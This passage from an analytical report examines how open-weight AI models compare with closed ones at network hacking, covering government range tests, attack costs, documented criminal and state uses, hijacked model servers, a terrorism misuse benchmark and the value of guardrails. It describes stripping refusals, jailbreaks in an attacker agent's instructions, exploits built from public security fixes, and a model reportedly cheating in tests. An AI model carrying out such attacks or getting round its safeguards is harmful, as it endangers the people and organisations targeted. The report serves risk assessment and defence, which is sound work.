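An attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but all 70 may stall at a step it can't do.

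### Kimi K3 finishes the range once

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the model's weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model of any kind to do so in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the lag between first complete attacks was only three months. The lag would be longer if measured by similar reliability, because the two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

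Whether an attacker must succeed on the first attempt or can keep trying depends on the target. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. An attacker can make seven attempts against a network that nobody is watching, but on a well-monitored network the first failure may alert the defenders.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's V8. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The score includes credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice through any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best American models did so through an average of 20.

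V8 is a difficult target, however. On Moonshot's own test, which used flaws in a range of real software, Kimi K3 built working exploits for a third of the tasks. It could write exploits, though its result on V8 shows that it was well behind the best closed models.

### Epoch AI's estimate

The research group Epoch AI combines results from several hacking tests into a single scale. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scores as well on that scale as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. Open models therefore seem to be somewhat further behind in hacking than in general ability.

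GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by Epoch's estimate it is level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compare it to Mythos Preview itself, because both models can build complete exploits without human help. The two comparisons are compatible, since a model can have one of Mythos Preview's most worrying skills and still score lower across a broad set of tests.

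Epoch demonstrated that skill in October. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in its source code before users receive them in an update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws and wrote attacks on six recent Firefox releases. An attacker could have stolen a user's files, saved passwords and login cookies just by getting them to load a malicious page. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing.

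Like the tasks in ExploitBench, these attacks began with a fix that pointed to the flaw. Finding a flaw with no such help is usually harder. But the targets were versions of a browser with about 200 million users, so the experiment is better evidence of possible harm than a score on an artificial puzzle.

A high score can also overstate what a model could do to a real target, if the model got its answers by a shortcut that exists only in the test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks, but that the model broke its instructions in separate tests.

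### Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now made that jump on AISI's cyber ranges, even though Moonshot tried to reduce the model's hacking ability before release.

In December, AISI reported on tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Both models used the same software and standard hacking tools (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

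| Range | What the attacker faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine and weak login methods turned off | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no passwords, facing one vulnerable website; the machines have current patches | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no deliberately planted way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

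The models were also close on average. On Doing Life, which has 23 steps, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19. On the advanced version, Mythos 5's best attempt ended at step 21.

These numbers make it unlikely that Kimi K3.1 Pro is far behind Mythos 5 at this kind of attack, but they don't show that the Chinese model is better. With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

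Faisal counts about four and a half months between the two releases. Someone who wanted to run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately had to wait longer, because Moonshot first offered the model through its own service. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot would release the weights on November 4, about a week and a half later.

The lag could also be longer than in this comparison. When Mythos 5 came out, Epoch AI described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, and ten attempts per range are too few to tell such similar models apart. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, then Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from April, and the lag was at least six months. Either figure is within the range UK AISI gave in July, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

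The strongest closed models have meanwhile moved ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which makes its success somewhat less impressive. Even so, the models found routes into the network that its builders had not intended.

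General test scores would not have predicted the results on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Kimi K3.1 Pro never succeeded, even though Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked higher in October on a widely used index of overall AI ability.

### What a successful attack costs

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* describes this figure as the average cost of the successful runs, so it apparently excludes the cost of failed runs.

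An attacker also pays for failed runs. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, ten attempts at Doing Life cost $420 and produce three successes, which is $140 per success. On the advanced version, the single success cost $420.

Failed runs may cost more, because a stuck model can keep working until it reaches its limit of 200 million tokens. *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a listing by ModelIndex.ai, shows that Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens for text sent to the model. At that price, a failed run that reached the limit would cost $400, and each success on Doing Life would cost about $975. Actual costs are probably much lower, because an agent mostly rereads its own earlier work, which Moonshot bills at a tenth of the price. Even $975 is small compared with what a criminal might earn from one break-in at a company.

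### Refusals change the comparison

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. For Mythos 5, AISI used a version with its safeguards disabled, and the UK-US test of Kimi K3 likewise used American models without their surrounding safeguards. Ordinary customers get the versions of these models with safeguards, which can behave very differently.

The AI safety nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking and dual-use biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test, according to The Next Web. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

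SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on such tasks. But its test can't have measured how far GLM-5.2 is behind Opus 4.7, because it produced no complete hacking score for Opus 4.7. The refusals also didn't show how Opus 4.7 would respond to someone determined to get past them. GLM-5.2 did refuse most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, which would fit with SaferAI's result if SaferAI's tasks didn't state a malicious purpose.

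A model's capability matters to an attacker only if they can get the model to help them. The public can use the model behind Mythos 5 only as Fable 5, which has strict hacking classifiers. Someone who can't get past those classifiers may get more hacking help from Kimi K3.1 Pro than from a closed model that scores higher. A skilled group with a working jailbreak or a stolen vetted account could still do better with the closed model.

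### How far the results apply to real networks

None of these ranges had active defenders to investigate alerts, change passwords or disconnect machines, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI acknowledges that the results on the two Doing Life ranges don't necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. The new ranges also lack the cloud services that a real attacker would encounter.

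In The Last Ones and Doing Life, the model starts with access to the network. A criminal would first have to get that access, perhaps with a stolen password. Kimi K3.1 Pro's one success on Doing Life Advanced shows that it can sometimes get in from outside, but it got in through a website that AISI had deliberately made vulnerable. Both Doing Life ranges also contained a complete route, which a real network may not have.

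All these simplifications make the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-run organisation. The simplifications matter less for the many small businesses that have antivirus software but nobody watching for intruders.

Other features of the tests could make open models look weaker than they are. UK AISI did not adapt its software to the open models in July and thinks it probably underestimated their best performance slightly. A criminal group that depends on one model has good reason to spend weeks building better tools for it.

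How well a model hacks also depends on its computing budget. Lyptus Research tested models on hacking tasks, measuring each task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. An attacker who uses more tokens than the testers did may therefore get further.

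AISI's December tests also left out exploit development, the skill that Moonshot says it reduced. Kimi K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 at moving through a badly secured network and still be well behind it at finding and exploiting new flaws. Such a gap might not show on the Doing Life ranges, where AISI had planted the weaknesses, but it would matter a lot against a network like Zero Energy.

### Why a steady lag still means rising danger

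The risk from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays constant, because the closed models keep improving and the open ones reach each new level a few months later.

Suppose the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every *d* months, and open models lag by *L* months. Then:

open(*t*) = closed(*t* − *L*) = closed(*t*) × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

Lyptus Research estimated that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months and that the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, which means that open models can handle tasks half as long as closed ones can. In early 2026 the best closed models managed tasks of about three hours, so the best open ones would have managed about an hour and a half. If both trends continued for a year, closed models would reach about 13 hours and open models about six and a half. Open models would still lag by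 5.7 months and handle tasks half as long, but anyone could download a model that handles tasks more than four times as long as the best open model could a year earlier.

Progress may be faster than that. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. At that rate, open models with a lag of 5.7 months would manage tasks only 43% as long as closed models could, a wider gap than under slower progress. But the length of tasks open models could manage would also grow nearly sixfold in a year.

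The ranges show the same pattern. In June, the best open-weight model usually stalled about a third of the way through a weakly defended network. In July, another got all the way through that network once in ten attempts. By November, people could download a model that sometimes broke into a network with antivirus and basic hardening.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises organisations on security, expects this to continue. Martin reports its assessment that during 2027 open-weight models will probably reach the level of the best closed models from late 2026. That fits the measured lag of four to seven months. If the lag stayed the same, a closed model from November 2026 would have an open-weight match between March and June 2027. If the forecast is right, anyone will be able to download a model that can beat Zero Energy.

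The forecast could be wrong if the leading open-weight developers run short of computing power or stop publishing their strongest models. More capable hacking also doesn't always mean more damage, since defenders can use the months in between to find and repair flaws.

### The hardware needed

Publishing the weights of a very large model doesn't make it easy to run. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An AI processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold a small part of that:

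1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5

So the weights alone fill 18 processors. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which can be very long in an attack that takes hours. These processors usually come eight to a server, so an attacker would need at least three servers. Some newer processors have 288 gigabytes of memory, and five of those would hold the weights.

Kimi K3 uses only some of its weights for each token, a design that Maier calls a mixture of experts. This reduces computing but not memory, because the next token may need different weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits may lower Kimi K3's quality only slightly, since Moonshot serves Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base, in a 4-bit format.

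Renting makes these requirements much easier to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each processor costs $25,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent. Three servers with a total of 24 processors would cost $600,000 to buy but only $72 an hour to rent, so a five-hour attack would cost $360. That is much more than the $42 AISI reported, because AISI paid for a service that spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. An attacker could also spread the cost by attacking several targets at once on the same servers.

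The rental company would know who was paying, unless the attacker used somebody else's cloud account, as the intruder in Google's investigation did. An attacker could also avoid needing the hardware by using Moonshot's own service, as AISI did. Moonshot could then watch the requests and close the account, but AISI's experience suggests that the model itself would rarely refuse.

Even these controls do not reach smaller models. A model with 35 billion weights needs 17.5 gigabytes of memory when each weight is stored in 4 bits. That fits on a high-end gaming graphics card, so a person can run the model without anyone else knowing. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on such cards matched the general performance of the best models from a year or less earlier.

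If that pattern has held and extends to hacking, a home computer could now run a model comparable to Opus 4.5, which got about as far through The Last Ones as GLM-5.2 did. That would be enough for only the first third of an attack on a weakly defended network. Both assumptions are uncertain, and small models may do worse on long attacks than their general scores suggest. They are better suited to shorter jobs such as writing scripts and disguising code, which made up much of the misuse Anthropic found in its 832 banned accounts.

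## How do unprotected models change the threat?

People can now download models that sometimes break into a weakly defended network. It is harder to tell whether attackers use them, because someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't appear in threat reports from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Most public evidence comes from attackers' mistakes and honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers put online to attract and record attacks.

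### Documented cases

The grades in this table rate the evidence that attackers used an open-weight or modified model, not the evidence for the attack itself. "Confirmed" means investigators identified such a model from the attackers' code, files or requests. "Probable" means the evidence points to one but leaves other explanations open, and "inferred" means the only evidence is indirect.

| Case | Grade | Basis | Known damage |
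|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sent to Ukrainian officials, July 2025 | Confirmed | The code named an open-weight Qwen model | Unclear |
| A lone operator's AI agent, spring 2026 | Confirmed | The operator's files and chat logs | Data taken from a few systems |
| Attack tool on a hijacked model server, June 2026 | Confirmed | Recorded requests | None, because it attacked only practice systems |
| Agent that Symantec recorded, summer 2026 | Probable | Instructions sent to a decoy | None observed |
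| Chinese state-linked groups, reported August 2026 | Probable | A research firm's investigations | Twice as many attacks, by the firm's count |
| Campaign against chip, defence and civic organisations, August to September 2026 | Inferred | A subject tag on the investigators' report | Access or data theft at 10 organisations |

Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described the 2025 malware LAMEHUG. On an infected computer, it prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to generate commands and then ran them. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's service, so Hugging Face could have seen the requests and blocked them.

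A month later, the security company ESET announced it had found ransomware that used a local copy of an OpenAI open-weight model to write its own code. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, which shows that finding a sample of malware doesn't mean anyone has used it in an attack.

The best-documented case of an agent running on an open-weight model comes from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking operator used the messaging app Telegram to send orders to an agent that used DeepSeek. The agent looked for targets, searched for published exploits and launched attacks without human help. When its first attempts failed, it looked for other serious flaws by itself (Poireault, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*).

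IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign had 460 targets and that the agent took login cookies from three compromised systems. But Unit 42 attributes the campaign's confirmed impact to manual exploitation, and all the fully autonomous attempts that Poireault lists failed. The agent probably helped most by finding targets quickly.

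It is unclear where the operator ran DeepSeek's model. If the operator used the company's own service, DeepSeek had a record of the requests and could have closed the account. If the operator used rented machines, no AI company had a record of them.

Unit 42 later investigated a more damaging campaign, in which human operators used an open-source agent program. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) has the subject tag "DeepSeek", which suggests that the model played some part but doesn't establish that it ran the attacks.

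TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) adds that the researchers couldn't always identify which model the groups used, though DeepSeek's were popular. The groups may also have grown or received new orders, so the doubling is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

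Guardrails seem to have influenced these groups' choice of model. *DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping* (Pérez Izquierdo, 2026) reports that in comparable tests, Claude and OpenAI's Codex refused to carry out attack tasks, while DeepSeek complied. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, says hackers also preferred DeepSeek to the more capable Kimi K3 because DeepSeek's safeguards were laxer. Anyone with Kimi K3's weights can try to remove its refusals, so this preference suggests that many attackers use models without modifying them.

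### Hijacked models

An attacker can use a self-hosted model without running one, because many organisations accidentally leave the models on their own servers open to the internet. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, cites independent researchers who found about 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries, all running one popular program that requires no password by default.

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent built to exploit such servers. Its operators had sent the agent's full instructions to a Symantec honeypot, apparently expecting a real model to carry them out. The instructions told the model to scan for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency for the attackers. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that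 the agent had about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

The honeypot recorded the instructions but didn't execute them, so Symantec saw an attack plan but no victims. The agent probably ran elsewhere, since its operators had built so much of it, but its success rate is unknown.

Unprotected models are also only part of this case. The agent looked for company gateways to paid AI accounts as well as self-hosted models, and its instructions included a jailbreak for commercial models. A request through a stolen gateway still has to get past the closed model's guardrails, although the provider would ban the gateway's owner rather than the attacker. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) lists this protection from bans, anonymity and free computing among the benefits for attackers. Symantec's researchers found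 none of the techniques new, but said combining them in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

Clark's own case, from the cloud security company Sysdig, comes closest to showing an attacker looking for a model with its refusals removed. In June 2026 someone used an exposed server for about eight and a half hours to run an automated attack tool, and came back two days later. The tool requested seven models by name, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its first requests included one for a version of Llama with the refusals removed. Its targets were all practice systems on private networks, and Clark says the tool might have a legitimate purpose, though stealing computing power is illegal either way.

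Honeypot statistics can make this activity look larger than it is. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, and Symantec's honeypot received more than 127,000 requests. The 14 decoys in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. But about three quarters of those requests only checked what was on the server, and only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 700, ever sent a request to generate anything. Some of those 700 may have been used only to get free access to a chatbot.

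Hijacking may also reduce one advantage of closed services, their convenient products. Zenity Labs found that one visitor to its honeypots had pointed Codex, OpenAI's coding program, at the decoy servers instead of OpenAI's models. An attacker can therefore use a polished commercial program with somebody else's unguarded model.

None of these cases shows an attacker using a stripped model on their own hardware to break into a real victim's systems, but that kind of use would be the hardest to discover.

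### Why no developer has a record

Running downloaded weights involves no contact with the developer, so the developer has no requests to save. But people run open-weight models in several ways, and some of these do leave records with another company:

| Where the model runs | Who could see the requests |
|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer |
| Another company's hosting service | That company |
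| Somebody's exposed server | The server's owner, who usually isn't looking |
| Rented servers | Usually only the attacker, though the rental company knows which account pays |
| The attacker's own computer | Only the attacker |

Clark points out that the owner of an exposed server may notice an open connection and heavier computer use, but won't see a multi-stage attack. Investigators have only the traces on victims' networks and whatever the attacker reveals by mistake. For example, IT Brew reports that the DeepSeek agent accidentally started a file server in its own home directory, which let Unit 42's investigators read its configuration and chat logs.

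Missing records also make it harder to establish who was responsible. Anthropic could describe how GTG-1002 divided its work between people and Claude because it had records of the conversations. If the group had run a model on its own servers, its victims would have had to work this out from the intrusion. Lee argues in *Dark models* (2026) that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Local models probably add to that problem.

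### How stripped models respond to terrorists

Hacking cases show what some attackers did, but not how much more an unprotected model could help them than a guarded one. Tech Against Terrorism tested this for terrorism in its July 2026 pilot benchmark.

The team listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models. It worded each request three ways: with a harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as research. Each model got one attempt at each request, with no jailbreak or follow-up questions.

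The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway, so counting warnings would have made the guardrails look much better than they were. The graders judged that about a third of all answers gave real assistance.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection and planning operations. Developers seem to have prepared for the obvious questions and neglected much of what terrorist groups spend their time on.

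The two models stripped of their refusal training complied with almost everything, which set them clearly apart from the models that still had it. The split between closed and open models was less clear, with Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 both scoring only slightly higher than the model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

The team compared the models' answers with what a competent person could find online in a similar time, using software to run equivalent web searches. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions. The comparison makes the benchmark more informative than GAO's covert test, which had no such baseline.

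The pilot probably understates what a persistent user could get from the guarded models, because real users can ask again. The team graded an average of only about 90 answers per model, so minor differences in rank mean little, and two stripped models can't represent the thousands available. The tests show that removing refusals nearly eliminates a model's resistance to such requests, but they didn't measure whether a person could carry out an attack with the answers or how much attacks would increase.

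### What guardrails on closed models are still worth

Suppose a group of attackers wants to use a closed model. Let *b* be the share of this misuse that guardrails block, *p*_closed the chance that an attack succeeds with the closed model's help, and *p*_alternative the chance that it succeeds with whatever the blocked attackers use instead. Without guardrails, everyone succeeds at the rate *p*_closed. With guardrails, the average rate is:

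(1 − *b*) × *p*_closed + *b* × *p*_alternative

Subtracting this from *p*_closed gives the benefit of the guardrails:

benefit = *b* × (*p*_closed − *p*_alternative)

The numbers in the following table are invented, based on the assumptions that guardrails block 90% of misuse and that 10% of attacks succeed with the closed model.

| What blocked attackers do | Their chance of success | Successes per 1,000 attackers, with guardrails | Benefit |
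|---|---|---|---|
| Work without AI | 2% | 28 | 7.2 points |
| Use a weaker open model | 6% | 64 | 3.6 points |
| Use an equally good open model | 10% | 100 | 0 |

Without guardrails, 100 of the 1,000 attackers would succeed in every row. The same guardrails prevent 72 attacks in the first row and none in the last. A developer that measures only how much misuse it blocks would report blocking 90% in every row.

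The benefit of guardrails can also grow while more attacks succeed overall. Suppose both models improve, so that attacks succeed 30% of the time with the closed model and 20% with the open one. The benefit rises from 3.6 to 9 percentage points because the gap between the models has widened. But 210 of the 1,000 attackers now succeed despite the guardrails, compared with 64 before.

The formula leaves out several factors that increase the benefit of guardrails. One is that some blocked attackers don't switch to an open model. If half of the blocked attackers use an open model and have a 6% chance of success, and the other half work without AI and have a 2% chance, their average chance is 4% and the benefit of guardrails is 5.4 percentage points.

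The example also leaves out detection. Closed services keep records, so a developer may catch some attackers who get past the filters. If it stopped half of the successful ones in time, the guardrails would still be worth half a point even when the open model was just as good. Deterrence adds to this, because people who fear those records may never try, and so are not counted among the 1,000 attackers.

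Other omissions can make the formula overstate the benefit of guardrails. Guardrails probably block unskilled attackers more often than skilled ones. If unskilled attackers would mostly have failed anyway, multiplying the share blocked by an average success rate counts too many prevented attacks. The formula also ignores the harm to defenders whose legitimate requests the guardrails refuse.

Gomes argues that restricting access can push people from auditable services to ones that nobody can audit. Strict guardrails could therefore make attackers harder to detect, since a developer learns nothing from an attacker who has left. But much of Gomes's evidence is about people other than attackers. In one survey he cites, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees used prohibited AI tools. This shows that office workers get around restrictions, but not that criminals do so at a similar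 rate.

### Novices, criminals and states

Guardrails should help most against novices, provided they block much of what novices ask for, because a novice gains a lot from a capable model and may not know how to set up another one. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude and GPT-5.2 shows how large that gain can be. Uren reports that he gave vague, unskilled instructions and let Claude work out most of the attack. But guardrails rarely stopped him, so *b* was close to zero in his case and the guardrails had almost no benefit.

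Novices also have more alternatives than they used to. Someone who can't remove a model's guardrails can download a copy without them or pay a company that hosts one. Tech Against Terrorism argues that terrorists favour technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that an unprotected model on private hardware fits. That is true once somebody has set the model up, but a frightened or impulsive person who wants help immediately will more likely open a familiar chatbot, and a refusal there may be enough to stop them.

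Organised criminals can switch models much more easily, in a few minutes. The tool in Clark's case used closed and open models interchangeably, and the operator in Unit 42's DeepSeek case had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models and tried Claude Code and Codex.

Criminals also care about cost. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by the security company XBOW in which cheaper models, including GLM-5.2, did well on many hacking tasks. XBOW's Albert Ziegler says that users can afford to run these models for longer, which sometimes lets them overtake more expensive ones. Six months earlier, an open model would have got lost on a long task. For a criminal with a fixed budget, an open model may therefore achieve more for the same money, even if it does worse on a single attempt.

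Most criminals do not seem to have switched to open models yet. Cisco Talos studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed, and found that the hackers mostly used closed models and easily got around the guardrails, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The sample may favour closed models, because many of the logs came from computers running products such as Claude Code and Gemini. If the finding is roughly right, guardrails do little to stop these criminals today. Stronger guardrails would block more but would also drive more criminals to open models, so the remaining benefit would come mainly from tasks on which closed models are clearly better, such as finding new software flaws.

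Refusals hinder state attackers the least. States employ skilled hackers who succeed without AI, and they can afford the servers to run the largest open models and the staff to modify them. AI may mainly let them attack more targets with the same people, and an open model a few months behind the best is often good enough for that. When a state group uses a closed service, as GTG-1002 did, the developer's monitoring is probably more useful than the model's refusals, because it can reveal the operation and allow the developer to warn the victims.

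### Is the dispute over closed models moot?

Uren, who writes the *Seriously Risky Business* newsletter, argued in June 2026 that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over access to Mythos moot. He said that routine hacking no longer requires a leading model, and that the person who hacked the 14 companies could have automated the work just as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. But nobody tested this. The hacker used closed models, and an inexperienced hacker who depended on the model's judgement might have done worse with a smaller one.

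Uren also acknowledged that attackers couldn't yet ask an open model to run a fully automated campaign. Since then, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have each completed simulated attacks by themselves, which weakens that limit and supports his prediction about the direction of open models. But the best closed models have improved too, and by the formula a restriction is moot only when the alternative is equally good. Restricting Mythos 5 now does little to keep network attacks of its standard out of reach, but restricting GPT-6.2 Astra still limits access to attacks of the standard it can carry out.

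In the same issue of the newsletter, Uren says that criminal services often return within months after the police shut them down, but defends the shutdowns because rebuilding takes criminals time and effort. Guardrails on closed models can be worthwhile for the same reason, even if everyone they block eventually finds a substitute.

### Does the lag give defenders enough time?

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones and found a gap of four to seven months. In a passage that Martin quotes, AISI treats this lag as an early warning, because it shows roughly when anyone will be able to get the abilities of the best closed models. During those months, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model.

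The lag before unprotected models catch up with the strongest closed models protects people only if guardrails hold in the meantime. If attackers can easily jailbreak a closed model, they have its abilities from the first day. Preserving the lag may be the most useful thing that guardrails on the strongest models do, and they don't have to hold forever to do it.

The defenders also have to finish in time. As an invented example, suppose they take one month to find a flaw, one to write the fix and three to get it installed. They finish two months early if the lag is seven months, but if it is four, attackers have a month to exploit machines without the fix. Publishing the fix can make that month more dangerous, because attackers can work backwards from the fix to the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

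Some organisations will not finish preparing in any realistic period, because they have old equipment that nobody updates or no security staff. In the early months, only defenders with access to the closed model can use it to prepare. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reports that Unit 42 considers organisations unprepared for what is coming. Unit 42's parent company sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in saying this.

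The warning period can also be shorter than defenders expect. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the head start promised with Mythos Preview was disappearing, because GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up within a month. GPT-5.5 is a closed model with its own guardrails, so its arrival did not give the public an unprotected equivalent, but defenders then relied on two companies' guardrails instead of one.

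### Do open models help defenders more?

Supporters of open models point out that defenders can use them too, without refusals and without sending confidential data to another company. Their favourite example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 after its break-in. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) concludes that closed models aren't inherently safer. Honest users also far outnumber criminals, and Uren notes that researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open models.

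The number of attackers and defenders using unprotected models doesn't show which side benefits more, because one attacker can harm many organisations, while a defender who finds a flaw still has to get everyone to fix it. Hugging Face also had a skilled team and its own servers. A dental practice has neither, so a free model helps it only if its software supplier uses one. Self-hosting can also create new targets, since many of the exposed servers that attackers now look for belong to organisations that wanted to run their own models.

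Open models probably help software makers and well-staffed security teams a great deal. It is unclear whether these models help defenders more than attackers overall, because nobody has a good count of the attacks they prevent or the attacks they make possible.

### Risk compared with what already exists

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from closed models and older technology such as search engines. They proposed first establishing the existing threat and defences, then looking for evidence of what risk open models add and asking how easily society could defend against it. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk of most kinds.

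A model's dangerous answer is weak evidence of added risk if the same information is on the first page of a web search, so Tech Against Terrorism compared models' answers with search results. New models can be compared with existing ones in the same way. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's exploit test, so by that measure Moonshot's release of Kimi added little to what attackers could already download.

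The weakness is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attacks succeed 2% of the time without AI and that four successive open models raise this to 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added only two percentage points, but together the four models have made attacks five times as likely to succeed. Developers of closed models can likewise argue for loosening their guardrails because an open model already gives the help they refuse.

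Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that it also allows comparing a new model with what was available a year or two ago, not just with last month's release. The longer comparison shows how much the threat has grown, and the shorter one shows how much withholding this one model would achieve.

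## What can be done about models that cannot be recalled?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withhold them. Websites can still remove some copies, governments can regulate the companies within their reach, and everyone else can make their own computers harder to attack. Measures taken before release can prevent the most harm, but they depend on developers testing a model thoroughly and holding it back if the results are bad.

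### Testing the worst version first

Testing a model in the form its developer plans to release shows how often it refuses. A criminal can remove the refusals, and a well-funded one can also train the model to be better at hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did both to gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but too little money to build such a model from scratch.

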